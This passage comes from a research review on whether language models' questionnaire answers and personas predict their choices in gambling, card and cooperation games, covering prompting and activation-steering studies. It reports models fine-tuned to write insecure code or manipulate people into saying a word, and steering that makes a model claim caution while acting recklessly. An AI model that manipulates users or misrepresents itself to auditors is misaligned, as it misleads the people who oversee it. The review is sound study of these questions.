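| Seeks the highest average payoff and weighs gains and losses evenly | 3.11 | 7.7 | 15% |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 4.45 | 12.1 | 27% |
| Thinks risks are worthwhile and leans towards the bolder option | 7.18 | 14.7 | 58% |
| None | 4.26 | 11.6 | 24% |

The differences are large, but the behaviour didn't always match the words. The persona in the top row almost defines risk neutrality, yet it produced the most cautious play of the three and the lowest earnings, despite having the strongest emphasis on average payoff. Okada and colleagues use it as their "averse" persona because of how the model behaved with it. Two openly cautious personas had an even stronger effect in a preliminary test, where all 100 copies of the model with these personas chose location 1, worth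 a single point, in every round.

The sharpest contrast comes from *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), a gambling study by a single independent researcher. GPT-4.1 played a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor character. In each round it could bet or walk away, up to a limit of 50 rounds. Each character played 150 sessions, split evenly between three machines: one on which the player broke even on average, one on which the player lost an average of 30 cents per dollar bet, and one that became more favourable to the player after losses.

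The rich character lasted an average of 1.1 rounds, the middle-income one 7.8 and the poor one 37.4. The published counts imply that the rich character placed 16 bets in 150 sessions. They also imply that the poor one chose to leave about five times, and otherwise played until it reached the limit or, presumably, ran out of money.

Dubedy explains this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to escape a loss. But the prompts also gave the characters different goals. The rich character started with $10,000 and the goal "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." The poor one had $50 and the goal "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." A simpler explanation is that the model followed these instructions, which would produce much the same pattern. Swapping the two goals would help to show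 how much of the difference comes from them.

In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), researchers from University College London and the bank NatWest gave GPT-4o characters that were low, middling or high on one Big Five trait. A character low in conscientiousness, for example, was "very messy, very irresponsible, very lazy". They asked for the smallest sum the model would accept instead of a gamble, and let it reason before answering. From its answers they estimated α in the utility function *x*^α for gains. An α of 1 means the model is risk-neutral, and a lower α means it is risk-averse.

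Without a persona, GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral. With one, α correlated at 0.63 with the persona's openness and at 0.28 with its extraversion, both in the direction found in people. The correlation with conscientiousness was −0.25 and not significant. Han and colleagues' self-regulation persona raised conscientiousness more than any other trait, so the two studies don't really conflict on that point. None of the personas made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains.

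Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, moved a model gradually between opposite characters in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum, here $100 with a coworker. They ran the model with a "high" and a "low" version of a trait and combined the two sets of next-word probabilities:

*P*(high) + λ[*P*(high) − *P*(low)], rescaled to form a probability distribution.

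A higher λ moves the character further towards the "high" end of a trait. The amount given away correlated with λ at 0.74 for honesty-humility (a trait covering sincerity, fairness and modesty), 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. The three traits rank in the same order by how strongly they relate to giving in people. The null result for emotionality suggests that the changes in giving come from the character's traits rather than the method itself.

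The honesty-humility prompt, however, describes the model as never taking advantage of others, which is close to an instruction on how to split the money. The researchers also tested extreme values of λ, from −30 to 30 in steps of 10. The formula uses the high character alone when λ is 0 and the low one alone when λ is −1, so six of the seven settings exaggerate the contrast well beyond what either prompt would produce by itself.

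### Why some personas change choices and others don't

The content of the persona probably explains most of the disagreement. Okada and colleagues tested this in a small pilot with the same model and game, using three kinds of persona at five levels from cautious to bold. They estimated an exponent for risk attitude that works like α, with 1 as risk-neutral. The exponent ranged from 0 to 1.34 with stated intentions about risk, from 0 to 1.35 with simple labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", and from 0.07 to 0.92 with Big Five descriptions. The Big Five descriptions changed the model's choices but, as with GPT-4o, never made it risk-seeking. "Disciplined" and "goal-oriented" have even less to do with risk, so a null result for those words is unsurprising.

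*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment outside gambling. Three models played 10 characters in three investigation games. The games had the same actions and resources, but one was about a disease, one about a computer fault and one about a murder. A character behaved consistently across the stories when its description contained words that matched actions in the game. When the researchers deleted those words from one such character's description, its consistency fell by 95%. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the character did, so a character that bets boldly on a slot machine might not do so in a game with the same odds but a different story.

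The format of the task seems less important. Han and colleagues' models gave one number and never saw the result, whereas GPT-4o could reason first and GPT-4.1 could play many rounds. But a persona can still affect behaviour when the model gives only a short answer. In the foraging game, Llama 3.3 70B also answered with a single digit and no written reasoning, and the most cautious characters it played stayed at location 1 from the first round, before there was any feedback.

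Long games can make a persona's effect look bigger. If there is no round limit, a persona with a 10% chance of quitting each round lasts 10 rounds on average and one with a 5% chance lasts 20, so a difference of five percentage points in each decision doubles the average length of the session.

Yang and colleagues compared several ways to narrow the gap between self-reports and behaviour in seven models with assigned personalities. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning widened the gap by 0.06 on average. Reminding the model of its persona narrowed it by 0.33, compared with 0.42 for their full procedure of naming traits and planning around them.

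Changing a trait can also have opposite effects in different models. As openness increased, GPT-4o took more risks for gains, but the older GPT-4-Turbo took fewer. Han and colleagues pooled 12 models in their persona analysis, so opposite effects could have cancelled out, as happened in their earlier results for agreeableness and sycophancy.

GPT-4-Turbo also seems to have responded to particular words. Its risk-taking rose with openness among the low-openness characters, and again among the middling and high ones, but not across the two groups. The groups' descriptions used opposite adjectives, such as "socially conservative" and "socially progressive". The researchers suspect that the model linked each set of adjectives to risk separately, without a single concept of openness that covered both.

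Role-play based on stereotypes could explain much of this, including the poor character's reckless gambling. Dubedy acknowledges that the data can't separate a stereotype from a learned version of prospect theory, and suggests that the distinction may not matter much if both predict the same behaviour. But it matters when these characters stand in for real people, because a stereotype can be wrong. GPT-4.1's running commentary on its own play was also an unreliable guide to its strategy. In 302 replies where the poor character played the losing machine, the model described its emotional state as cautious and its strategy as risk-seeking.

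### How far personas move ratings and behaviour

The four studies with large effects on choices show that prompts can control behaviour, but none of them gave the same characters a questionnaire to see whether their answers predicted their choices. Yang and colleagues measured both self-reports and behaviour. They told 14 models to be high (a target score of 4 on the five-point scale) or low (a target of 2) on each Big Five trait, and recorded how far each measure was from the target.

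The self-reports were off by 0.44 points on average and the behaviour by 0.59. The behaviour was further off in 12 of the 14 models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the self-reports were off by 0.31 points and the behaviour by 0.54.

If a persona had no effect, a model would get the same score *b* whether the target was high or low. With *b* between 2 and 4, it would miss the high target by 4 − *b* and the low one by *b* − 2, so its average miss would be 1 point whatever *b* is. The average of 0.59 therefore means that the personas changed behaviour in these scenarios, though not as much as they should have. The exception was the tiny Qwen3-1.7B, which missed by more than 0.9 on both measures, so its instructions seem to have had little effect.

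These results are less negative than Han and colleagues', probably because Yang and colleagues designed each scenario around the trait being tested. Developers still have reason to be careful, because a questionnaire can show that a model has absorbed its persona but overstate how closely the model will act on it.

### Training the choices and asking for the words

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) reversed the experiment by changing models' choices and then asking the models to describe themselves. They trained the models on examples of economic decisions in which the model took the risky option, such as an even chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The models could still report that they were risk-seeking, although they had not been trained to describe themselves.

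Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. After training it on risky choices, they asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how its training had changed its choices between lotteries, and how risk-seeking it was from 0 to 100. They classed an answer as self-aware if it matched the trained behaviour, and all the answers did. The share was lower for two other trained behaviours from the original study, at about 85% for a model trained to write insecure code and between 56% and 72% for one trained to trick people into saying a particular word.

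The required change to the model was remarkably small. Bozoukov and colleagues left the original weights *W* alone and trained only two short lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, in a single layer. For an input *x*, the layer then produces

*Wx* + *c*(*a* · *x*)*b*,

where *c* is a fixed constant. Since *a* · *x* is a single number, the training can only push the layer's output forwards or backwards along one direction, *b*. Even adding one fixed direction to the model's internal activity, known as a steering vector, gave the same perfect score.

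This simplicity makes it doubtful that the model has drawn a conclusion from observing its own choices. A general push towards anything associated with risk would make it both pick the gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that such models may be adopting "self-aware personas" for particular contexts. A harder test would be to train a model to gamble with money but play safe with health, and then ask it about each. Different answers would suggest that the model knows its own choices, because a general push towards risk would give the same answer to both questions.

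If the same change makes a model both gamble and say that it gambles, its self-report might be good enough for predicting behaviour, whether or not the model has any self-knowledge. The evidence is narrow, because the training and the questions both concerned choices between risky and safe options. Bozoukov and colleagues didn't test whether the model would also turn more cards or rate its self-regulation lower.

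The effect also transferred poorly between topics. Directions learned from risky choices made only about 20% of the answers about insecure code self-aware, and directions learned from insecure code did so for about 10% of the answers about risk. Training a model on lotteries would therefore probably not make its self-descriptions honest in general.

Training can therefore make models' self-descriptions match their choices, at least when they are trained on the choices first and then asked about the same behaviour. Ordinary instruction tuning may instead teach models how to talk about themselves without training them to make matching decisions. That would be consistent with the flattering questionnaire scores and the unchanged number of cards flipped. Han and colleagues propose rewarding models for consistent behaviour in psychological tasks, such as staying honest when uncertain, but they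 haven't tested whether the models' self-descriptions would change to match.

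## Changing a model's internal activity instead of its prompt

A persona prompt can change a model's questionnaire answers just by supplying words that resemble the items. An instruction to be "disciplined" suggests how to rate "is a reliable worker", but not how many cards to turn. Steering changes the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the prompt. In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues used steering to test whether one internal change would affect both models' answers about risk and how much risk they took.

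### How steering works

A language model turns each word or word fragment it reads into a list of several thousand numbers, and each of its layers updates that list. Researchers can record the numbers and also change them. To build a steering vector for boldness, they run the model on bold and cautious texts, average its activity for each, and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activity (bold) − average activity (cautious).

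If the list had only two numbers, and they averaged (3, 1) for bold texts and (1, 2) for cautious ones, the direction would be (2, −1). The researchers then ask the model something else and add the direction as it answers:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction.

A positive strength should make the model bolder and a negative one more cautious. Kocielnik and colleagues tested both and measured the effect as the difference between the two scores. They set the strength according to how much the model's activity normally varied along the direction they were changing.

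This method is useful because it changes the model's internal activity in exactly the same way during the questionnaire and the game. The two tasks take place in separate conversations and neither prompt mentions the trait, so the model can't be copying words from the prompt or following its own earlier answers. If one attitude to risk shapes both its ratings and its choices, and the direction captures that attitude, both should change. If only one changes, the direction hasn't captured a shared cause, though the model might still have one.

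However, the same steering can have less effect in one context than in another. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered a model along extraversion and asked it to pick the five of ten statements that fitted it best. Steering changed its picks, but the effect disappeared when the prompt also described a character. The rules and payoffs of a card game might override steering in the same way, whereas a questionnaire item gives the model little other information to use.

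### Why researchers also push in random directions

Almost any large change to a model's activity will alter its answers somewhat, so Kocielnik and colleagues steered each model in eight random directions at matching strengths and measured how much the results varied. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. They repeated each test under 20 conditions, so a change of a fraction of a card could have looked significant if they had only tested whether it differed from zero.

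*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes stricter controls. One used the same examples as the real direction but shuffled which counted as positive. Another disrupted the model's answers to unrelated prompts about as much as the real direction did. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the study's scale, and the controls had almost none. Such controls show that a direction's content matters, but not that it is what the researchers intended.

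### Descriptions change ratings but not choices

Kocielnik and colleagues studied four small open-weight models: Ministral-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models completed the card and balloon tasks and two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and DOSPERT, which covers risky activities. The researchers combined each model's Big Five scores into a single measure of how closely the model matched the typical personality of a risk-taker.

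They built directions in nine ways, which fall into four families. The table gives each family's median effect in standard deviations of the random effects, so anything below 3.5 doesn't count.

| Source of the direction | What the bold side looked like | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 methods) | "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
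| The model's own choices (2 methods) | Rounds in which the model tended to turn many cards | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers (3 methods) | Someone who "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions (2 methods) | "open-minded, imaginative, curious" | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Five methods used descriptions of a person, either a risk-taker or a Big Five profile. Testing them on four models and two tasks gave 40 combinations, none of which changed behaviour more than the random control did. On the two questionnaires, 31 of 40 combinations changed the answers more than the control did, with the models describing themselves as bigger risk-takers.

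Even when the push was up to eight times its usual strength, the average effect of these directions on choices stayed within the random range. In Qwen, though, some of the stronger pushes made the model more cautious with cards.

The changes in self-report may also be shallow. One Big Five direction came from phrases such as "extremely outgoing, energetic, sociable", and one of the questionnaire's items is "is outgoing, sociable", so a direction that makes a model agree with that item may have captured little more than the words. Directions built from a bare instruction to choose large quantities also changed the personality score about as much as directions built from some of the trait descriptions.

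When the researchers gave the models the same descriptions as ordinary prompts, the models' choices always shifted in the intended direction, as they did with the risk personas in the foraging game. For the thrill-seeking description, steering at the usual strength had about 1% of the prompt's effect on choices and 6% of its effect on ratings. At eight times that strength, it had 7% and 21%, so the steering direction lacked most of what the prompt did.

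Even so, the prompts followed a similar pattern. On the researchers' log-odds scale, descriptions of people typically shifted choices less than a fifth as much as they shifted ratings, while task instructions shifted both about equally. Log-odds changes in card choices and in ratings aren't really equivalent, so comparing the two kinds of prompt is more informative than either ratio alone.

### The model's own choices barely carry over to another game

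Directions built from the model's own choices had the opposite effect. They changed behaviour in all 16 combinations of method, model and task, and did so far more than any other family of directions, but self-report mostly stayed within the random range.

The researchers computed these directions without using descriptions. In one method, they gave a model 32 versions of the card game with different payoffs and ranked the versions by how many cards it expected to turn. They then subtracted its average activity on the lower 16 from its average activity on the upper 16.

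The resulting method reliably makes a model turn more cards, but it had almost no effect on the balloon task. One direction built from balloon choices shifted the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. Across all directions in this family, only 7% of the effect carried over to the other task.

The simplest interpretation is that the card and balloon games don't measure the same disposition in these models, just as they don't seem to in people. If a direction that makes a model bold with cards doesn't make it bold with balloons, the model may have no general boldness for a questionnaire to measure. That would be a problem in addition to any mismatch between the questionnaire and the card task.

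The direction might not represent boldness. A model may turn more cards in some versions because the payoffs are better, and the method doesn't separate generous payoffs from a willingness to take risks. Adding the direction could make the model treat every round as if the payoffs were generous. It would then turn more cards without changing its attitude to risk, and its behaviour with balloons and its questionnaire answers needn't change. A fairer test would compare bold and cautious answers to the same round.

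### "Take maximum risks" as an instruction to pick a big number

Only the directions built from task instructions seemed to change both the models' self-reports and their choices. They had a larger effect than the control in 11 of 16 combinations for behaviour and 24 of 32 for self-report. A direction built from "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" could have captured a general willingness to take risks, which would be the best evidence yet that self-reports and choices share a cause.

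But the instruction also tells the model to choose a large number. To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for possible shortcuts. One contrasted "Always turn over many cards" with the same sentence about few cards. Another contrasted instructions to choose a large number with instructions to choose a small one, each given alongside everyday questions such as how many copies to print. Others covered the format of rating scales and the habit of agreeing with questionnaire items.

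The "many cards" direction shifted the card score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the command to take maximum risks. An instruction about quantity that didn't mention risk produced more apparently risky play than an instruction to take risks.

The researchers then removed the shortcuts from their directions. For a direction *v* and a shortcut *q* of length 1, the subtraction is

*v* − (*v* · *q*)*q*,

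which takes away the part of *v* that points along *q*. If *v* is (2, −1) and the shortcut is (1, 0), what remains is (0, −1). With all twelve shortcuts removed, the task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (the 95% interval runs from 18% to 47%), while directions from the model's own choices kept 74%. Most of the loss came from cues about quantity. Removing the rating-scale format alone made no difference.

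The 32% is a high estimate, because it is an average that gives more weight to the more precise results, and another way of averaging gives 14%. The remaining effect did not exceed the random control at any strength. Much more of the effect on self-report remained, about 65%, so without their quantity cues the task instructions worked like the descriptions of people.

The researchers point out that any shortcut they missed would make the remaining effect look too large. The effect could also look too small. Taking more risk in the card game means turning more cards, so removing a direction for "many cards" may also remove some real willingness to take risks. The experiment can't determine exactly how much of the effect was a shortcut, but it does show that moving both outputs is poor evidence of a shared disposition when the instruction names the answer.

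Similar shortcuts appear outside risk-taking. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built directions to change how models judged social behaviour in a multiple-choice test where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. When they reassigned the letters, the directions still pushed models towards the old letter more than towards the intended meaning. In a different set of moral judgements, the directions pushed models towards the intended meaning instead. A steering result in one answer format can therefore be hard to interpret until someone repeats it in another.

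### Separate directions, but perhaps some shared steps

The directions that changed behaviour and those that changed self-report were nearly at right angles, as unrelated directions usually are in a space with thousands of dimensions. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed everything the behavioural directions shared with the self-report ones, the behavioural effects stayed above 90% of their original size.

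This suggests that the mismatch isn't only a result of how researchers phrase their questions, but it doesn't show that models produce ratings and choices by entirely separate processes. When the researchers also removed the twelve shortcut directions from the model's activity throughout the calculation, steering no longer affected self-report in any of the four families. Removing twelve random directions left the effect almost intact. Different starting points may therefore lead through the same later steps, perhaps the ones that turn an inclination into a number. But the removal also changed the models' answers without steering, so it may simply have damaged their ability to give ratings.

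Since a model's self-report and its behaviour were so loosely connected, the researchers tried to control both at once. They could move the two in the same direction in 91% of cases and in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, varying by model. Depending on the directions the researchers chose, the same model could report more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse. These two outcomes were about equally common in every model.

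Even without steering, the models' self-reports were barely linked to their behaviour. Changes of persona moved the two in opposite directions in 19 of 48 comparisons, which is no different from chance. But the steering result still matters to anyone who audits models by asking them questions. Kocielnik and colleagues call self-report a "weak tamper-prone signal" of behaviour, because someone with access to a model's internals could make it sound safer while making it act more recklessly. They haven't shown that this happens without deliberate tampering.

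### How far the results reach

All four models have between 7 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training, and the leading commercial models may be organised differently. Researchers outside the companies can't check, because steering requires access to a model's internals. Each game also involved only one decision, whereas an agent that trades all day sees its gains and losses, and its attitude might show up more clearly over many choices. The balloon scores are still based on only about 4% of each model's probability, and the unit based on random effects worked poorly for DOSPERT, so the 33.4 in the table is less trustworthy than the other figures.

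Averaging and subtracting also assumes that a model represents an attitude to risk as the same single direction in every context. If the model represents boldness with money differently from boldness with health, an average over both might describe neither. The failure of these directions to change behaviour would then be evidence about the method more than about the model.

The results may also depend on when the researchers recorded the activity. For task instructions and the model's own choices, they recorded it just before the model gave its number, but for most descriptions of people, they recorded it while the model read neutral text. Directions taken from activity at the moment of choosing could be better at changing choices. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the task-instruction directions came from that moment too and still lost most of their effect without the quantity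 cues.

### Directions that do change choices

*Your LLM, Your Style* reports more success with directions for 20 patterns of behaviour, including all five DOSPERT areas of risk, in seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers built each direction from written reasons for acting one way or the other in a specific situation. They then gave the models new situations with two sensible options. Averaged over the 20 patterns, the models chose the target option 21.3% of the time without steering, 82.7% when steered towards it and 9.6% when steered away.

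The effect also carried over to other roles. The gap between the two pushes was 79.6 percentage points when the model decided for itself and 67.4 points when it carried out a task for someone. By contrast, only 7% carried over between cards and balloons.

This complicates the idea that a model's risk-taking is tied to one task, but it doesn't contradict the main result. Choosing between two described strategies is closer to giving an opinion than choosing how many cards to flip at known odds is, and the situations varied the model's role but not the kind of behaviour tested. Without steering, the researchers found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire answers and behaviour. They didn't report whether steering along the directions changed the questionnaire answers, so we can't tell from the study whether answers and choices change together.

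The same choice can come from different tendencies, and counting choices would not distinguish them. In one situation, the model had to decide what to do with six bags of groceries. With a direction built from reasons for being spontaneous, it left them packed, and the reason in its response was that this felt flexible. A direction built from finished answers led to the same choice, but the reasons were not being in the mood and not thinking it mattered.

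Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, also started from a model's own choices, but found broader effects than Kocielnik and colleagues had. They had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles 3,000 times, each time keeping the gamble it chose and replacing the other. They used these choices to estimate how much the model liked each gamble, then found the direction in its internal activity that best predicted those preferences. Shifting the model's activity along this direction changed its choices between other gambles, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. It also changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities. A direction built from words such as "danger" and "safety" hardly changed its choices.

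Differences between the studies help to reconcile the results. The new gambles had the same form as the old ones, a choice between A and B, whereas the card and balloon tasks have different rules. Zhu and colleagues also picked the most responsive layer separately for each test, layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, so choices and ratings didn't get the same intervention. Kocielnik and colleagues designed their study to apply the same intervention across tests. Zhu and colleagues' ratings, such as how dangerous bungee jumping is, also weren't self-reports.

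*From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) provides similar evidence for broader traits. The researchers compared opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for single components of a model's activity that distinguished them. One component was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones, and it distinguished them just as well after the researchers reworded everything. Adjusting components like this changed the advice the model gave in new situations and its results on tests of social skill. The study used one model with 8 billion parameters, and the situations were again written scenarios, not games with payoffs.

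Adding a direction for a trait to a model's internal activity can also change its choices about money. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) recorded Qwen 2.5-7B's activity as it answered 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes under altruistic instructions and sometimes under selfish ones. Adding the difference between the two sets of activity raised the amount the model gave away in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100.

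Kocielnik and colleagues used almost the same method for one of their descriptions of a risk-taker, on a model from the same Qwen family, but it didn't change the model's behaviour in either the card or the balloon task. The content of the examples may explain why. Sun and Zhang's dilemmas included charitable giving, which is close to sharing $100 with a stranger. Kocielnik and colleagues asked their imaginary risk-taker about deadlines, holidays and a free afternoon, which have little to do with deciding how many cards to turn.

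Closely related examples don't guarantee consistency, though. When Sun and Zhang steered the same model towards forgiveness, another model rated its replies as more forgiving. But in a game where its partner had already betrayed its trust, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence while sending less money.

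## Games of sharing, trust and cooperation

Sun and Zhang's steered model contradicted itself only if sending money is a sign of trust. Economists have long treated people's choices in a few simple games as signs of traits such as trust, and researchers now do the same with language models.

### The rules, and the traits behind the moves

In the *dictator game*, one player divides $100 with a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish player gives nothing, so researchers treat the amount given as a measure of altruism.

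In the *ultimatum game*, the second player can refuse the first player's offer. If the first player offers $30 out of $100 and the second accepts, the first keeps $70 and the second gets $30. If the second refuses, both get nothing. Researchers read offers as a sign of fairness and refusals as a sign of spite, since a player who refuses gives up $30 to cost the other player $70.

In the *trust game*, an investor with $100 sends some of it to a banker, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. If the investor sends $60, the banker receives $180 and might return $90, which leaves the investor with $130 and the banker with $90. If the banker returns nothing, the investor has only $40. Researchers usually measure trust by the amount sent and reciprocity by the amount returned.

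In one version of the *public goods game*, four players with $20 each choose how much to put into a common pot, and each then receives an amount equal to half the pot. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $40. If one player keeps their $20, the pot is only $60, so that player ends up with $50 and the others with $30 each. Each dollar contributed costs the contributor 50 cents and earns the other three 50 cents each, so contributing counts as cooperation.

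Players can make the same move for very different reasons. Suppose a selfish player in the ultimatum game has $100 to divide and thinks the other player will certainly accept $50 but has only a 50% chance of accepting $20. Offering $50 earns the selfish player $50, while offering $20 earns $40 on average, so fear of rejection is enough to make even a selfish player split the money equally.

The recipient in the dictator game cannot reject a gift, but giving half is still ambiguous. The player may be generous, or may follow a norm of splitting things evenly without caring much about the other person. A language model may also produce the answer it predicts is expected. Its training data probably includes many descriptions of these games, and because it is not paid, it loses no money by answering generously. Sending money in the trust game is also ambiguous, because an investor who expects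 nothing back might still send $60 so that someone else receives $180.

There is some evidence that people's choices in these games reflect traits. According to *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, people who rate themselves as more polite (an aspect of agreeableness) tend to divide money more fairly in the dictator game, and people who are fair or cooperative in one game tend to be so in the others.

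### ChatGPT takes a survey and plays the games

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early comparison in *A Turing Test*, published in PNAS in 2024. They gave two chatbots, ChatGPT-3 (GPT-3.5-Turbo) and ChatGPT-4, a Big Five questionnaire and six games, and repeated every question and every role in 30 separate sessions. They compared the results with questionnaire answers from 19,719 people and game choices from 88,595 others, mostly students.

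The chatbots were more generous than the typical person. Many people gave nothing in the dictator game or contributed nothing to the public good, but the chatbots always gave something. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. ChatGPT-4 cooperated in the first round of a repeated version of this game in 91.7% of sessions, while 45.1% of people did so.

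In contrast to their play in the games, the chatbots' questionnaire answers suggested that they were less agreeable than most people. ChatGPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than only 32.4% of people, and ChatGPT-3 higher than only 17.2%. Mei and colleagues treated the questionnaire and the games as complementary measures of different things. Their main analysis compared the chatbots with people on each measure but didn't test whether questionnaire scores predicted play, and two models would have provided almost no data for such a test.

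The low agreeableness may not be a stable finding. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the Big Five Inventory in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, and its agreeableness averaged 4.24 out of 5. Their human comparison data had a mean of 3.66 and a standard deviation of 0.72, so the model would score higher than about 79% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. The model scored well below the human average in one study and well above it in the other, but the two studies used different questionnaires and human samples.

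Mei and colleagues also looked for a single goal that would explain the chatbots' play. They assumed that a player maximises

*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff,

and found that *b* = 0.5 fitted both chatbots best, compared with 0.6 for people. A player with *b* = 0.5 wants the largest possible total and doesn't mind who gets it. This doesn't explain the even splits, because the total in the dictator game is $100 whatever the player gives. In the trust game, a player who wanted the largest total would send everything, since each dollar becomes three, but ChatGPT-4 usually sent half. (Mei and colleagues also tried a formula with the square roots of the payoffs, which does favour an even split when *b* = 0.5.)

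Several of ChatGPT-4's choices also fit a simpler rule, which is to pick the midpoint. It gave half as dictator, offered half in the ultimatum game and usually invested half in the trust game. In a risk game with 100 boxes, where each box opened earns money but one hidden bomb wipes out the winnings, it mostly opened 50. Opening 50 earns the most on average, and half is a fair split, but a player who always picked the midpoint would make the same four choices and look generous, fair, trusting and risk-neutral without having any of those traits. The rule doesn't fit every choice, though, because when asked for the smallest offer it would accept, ChatGPT-4 most often answered $1.

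### Stated preferences and choices in newer models

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared self-ratings with choices in 24 models. Each model rated 15 statements about its own altruism and made 17 choices between a selfish and an altruistic option, such as keeping $10 or splitting it equally. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the models rated themselves at 77.5% on average but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap".

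The gap is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. An average rating of 5.65 out of 7 isn't a prediction of how often a model will choose the altruistic option, and a researcher could widen or close the gap by picking harder or easier dilemmas. The model's task is also to advise a friend. In one scenario, a stranger is drowning and the friend can wait for help or swim out. Telling the friend to wait may simply be good advice.

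The correlation doesn't depend on matching the two scales. It was 0.36 across the 24 models (95% interval −0.04 to 0.66), so the data are compatible with no link and with a stronger one than psychologists usually find in people. Andric's pilot study had also offered a balanced middle option, and every model chose it every time, so the tendency to choose the middle evidently isn't limited to ChatGPT-4.

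Sakai and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory and a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The three models' agreeableness scores were almost identical, at 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27, so they can't predict the differences in how the models played. GPT-5, for example, often cooperated until the last round and then defected, when its opponent could no longer retaliate.

The researchers then told each model its own Big Five scores before it played. All three models cooperated more, and GPT-5 cooperated almost 100% of the time with opponents who cooperated or copied its last move. If the scores had already described what shaped the models' play, providing them should have made little difference. The scores seem to have worked as an instruction, much as questionnaires did when Kocielnik and colleagues left them in the conversation.

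Economists can also infer social preferences from small choices about money rather than self-descriptions. One such measure, social value orientation, shows how much weight someone gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) measured the social value orientation of eight models and had them play a *centipede game*. In this game, a pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. Two players take turns choosing whether to take 75% of the pot and end the game or pass.

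Play varied greatly between models but was fairly stable across prompts. The models' measured orientation, however, changed with the type of prompt and the order of the options, so it would be a poor guide to how they play. When the researchers told the models which orientation to adopt, those given a more prosocial one generally passed more often. Saponara and colleagues conclude that models can turn a stated preference into a matching strategy without having stable preferences of their own.

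The models also took the comprehension test from the original human experiment, and three of them passed it less than 23% of the time. One of these three, GPT-5.4 Mini, came closest to human play in one version of the game after adopting people's orientations. Human-like choices are therefore weak evidence that a model understands the rules, and even weaker evidence that it has a human-like motive.

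The most thorough comparison is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026). The researchers gave models 24 personas, such as one concerned about the environment, and used 15 standard economic tests to estimate how much each persona cared about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The same personas then played three group games, including a public goods game. To avoid mistaking poor planning for selfishness, the researchers estimated preferences together with decision-making habits, such as looking only one round ahead or repeating the last move.

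Preferences estimated from the standard tests didn't consistently predict play in the games. But a description fitted to play in one game did help to predict play in the others, so there was some consistency across games. Part of this consistency may come from the persona prompt, which stayed the same from game to game. The prompt can't fully explain the difference in how well the tests and the games predicted play, though, because the models had the same personas in both.

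*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) describes models as having "strategic personalities". Across 25 models, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, so a company that switched from it to GPT-5 Nano could see very different behaviour in negotiations.

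Results from other games make it harder to call this a general trait. In Affonso's games, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent defected. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the same model contributed 93.5% of its money in a public goods game. Players in that game could join a group with sanctions, and Llama almost always did, so its contributions may have been more prudent than cooperative. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator and ultimatum games but contributed less to the public good.

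Affonso randomised the letters that stood for each option but didn't test alternative stories for the games at scale. The personalities attributed to the models are therefore based largely on one description of each game.

### Forty versions of the same game

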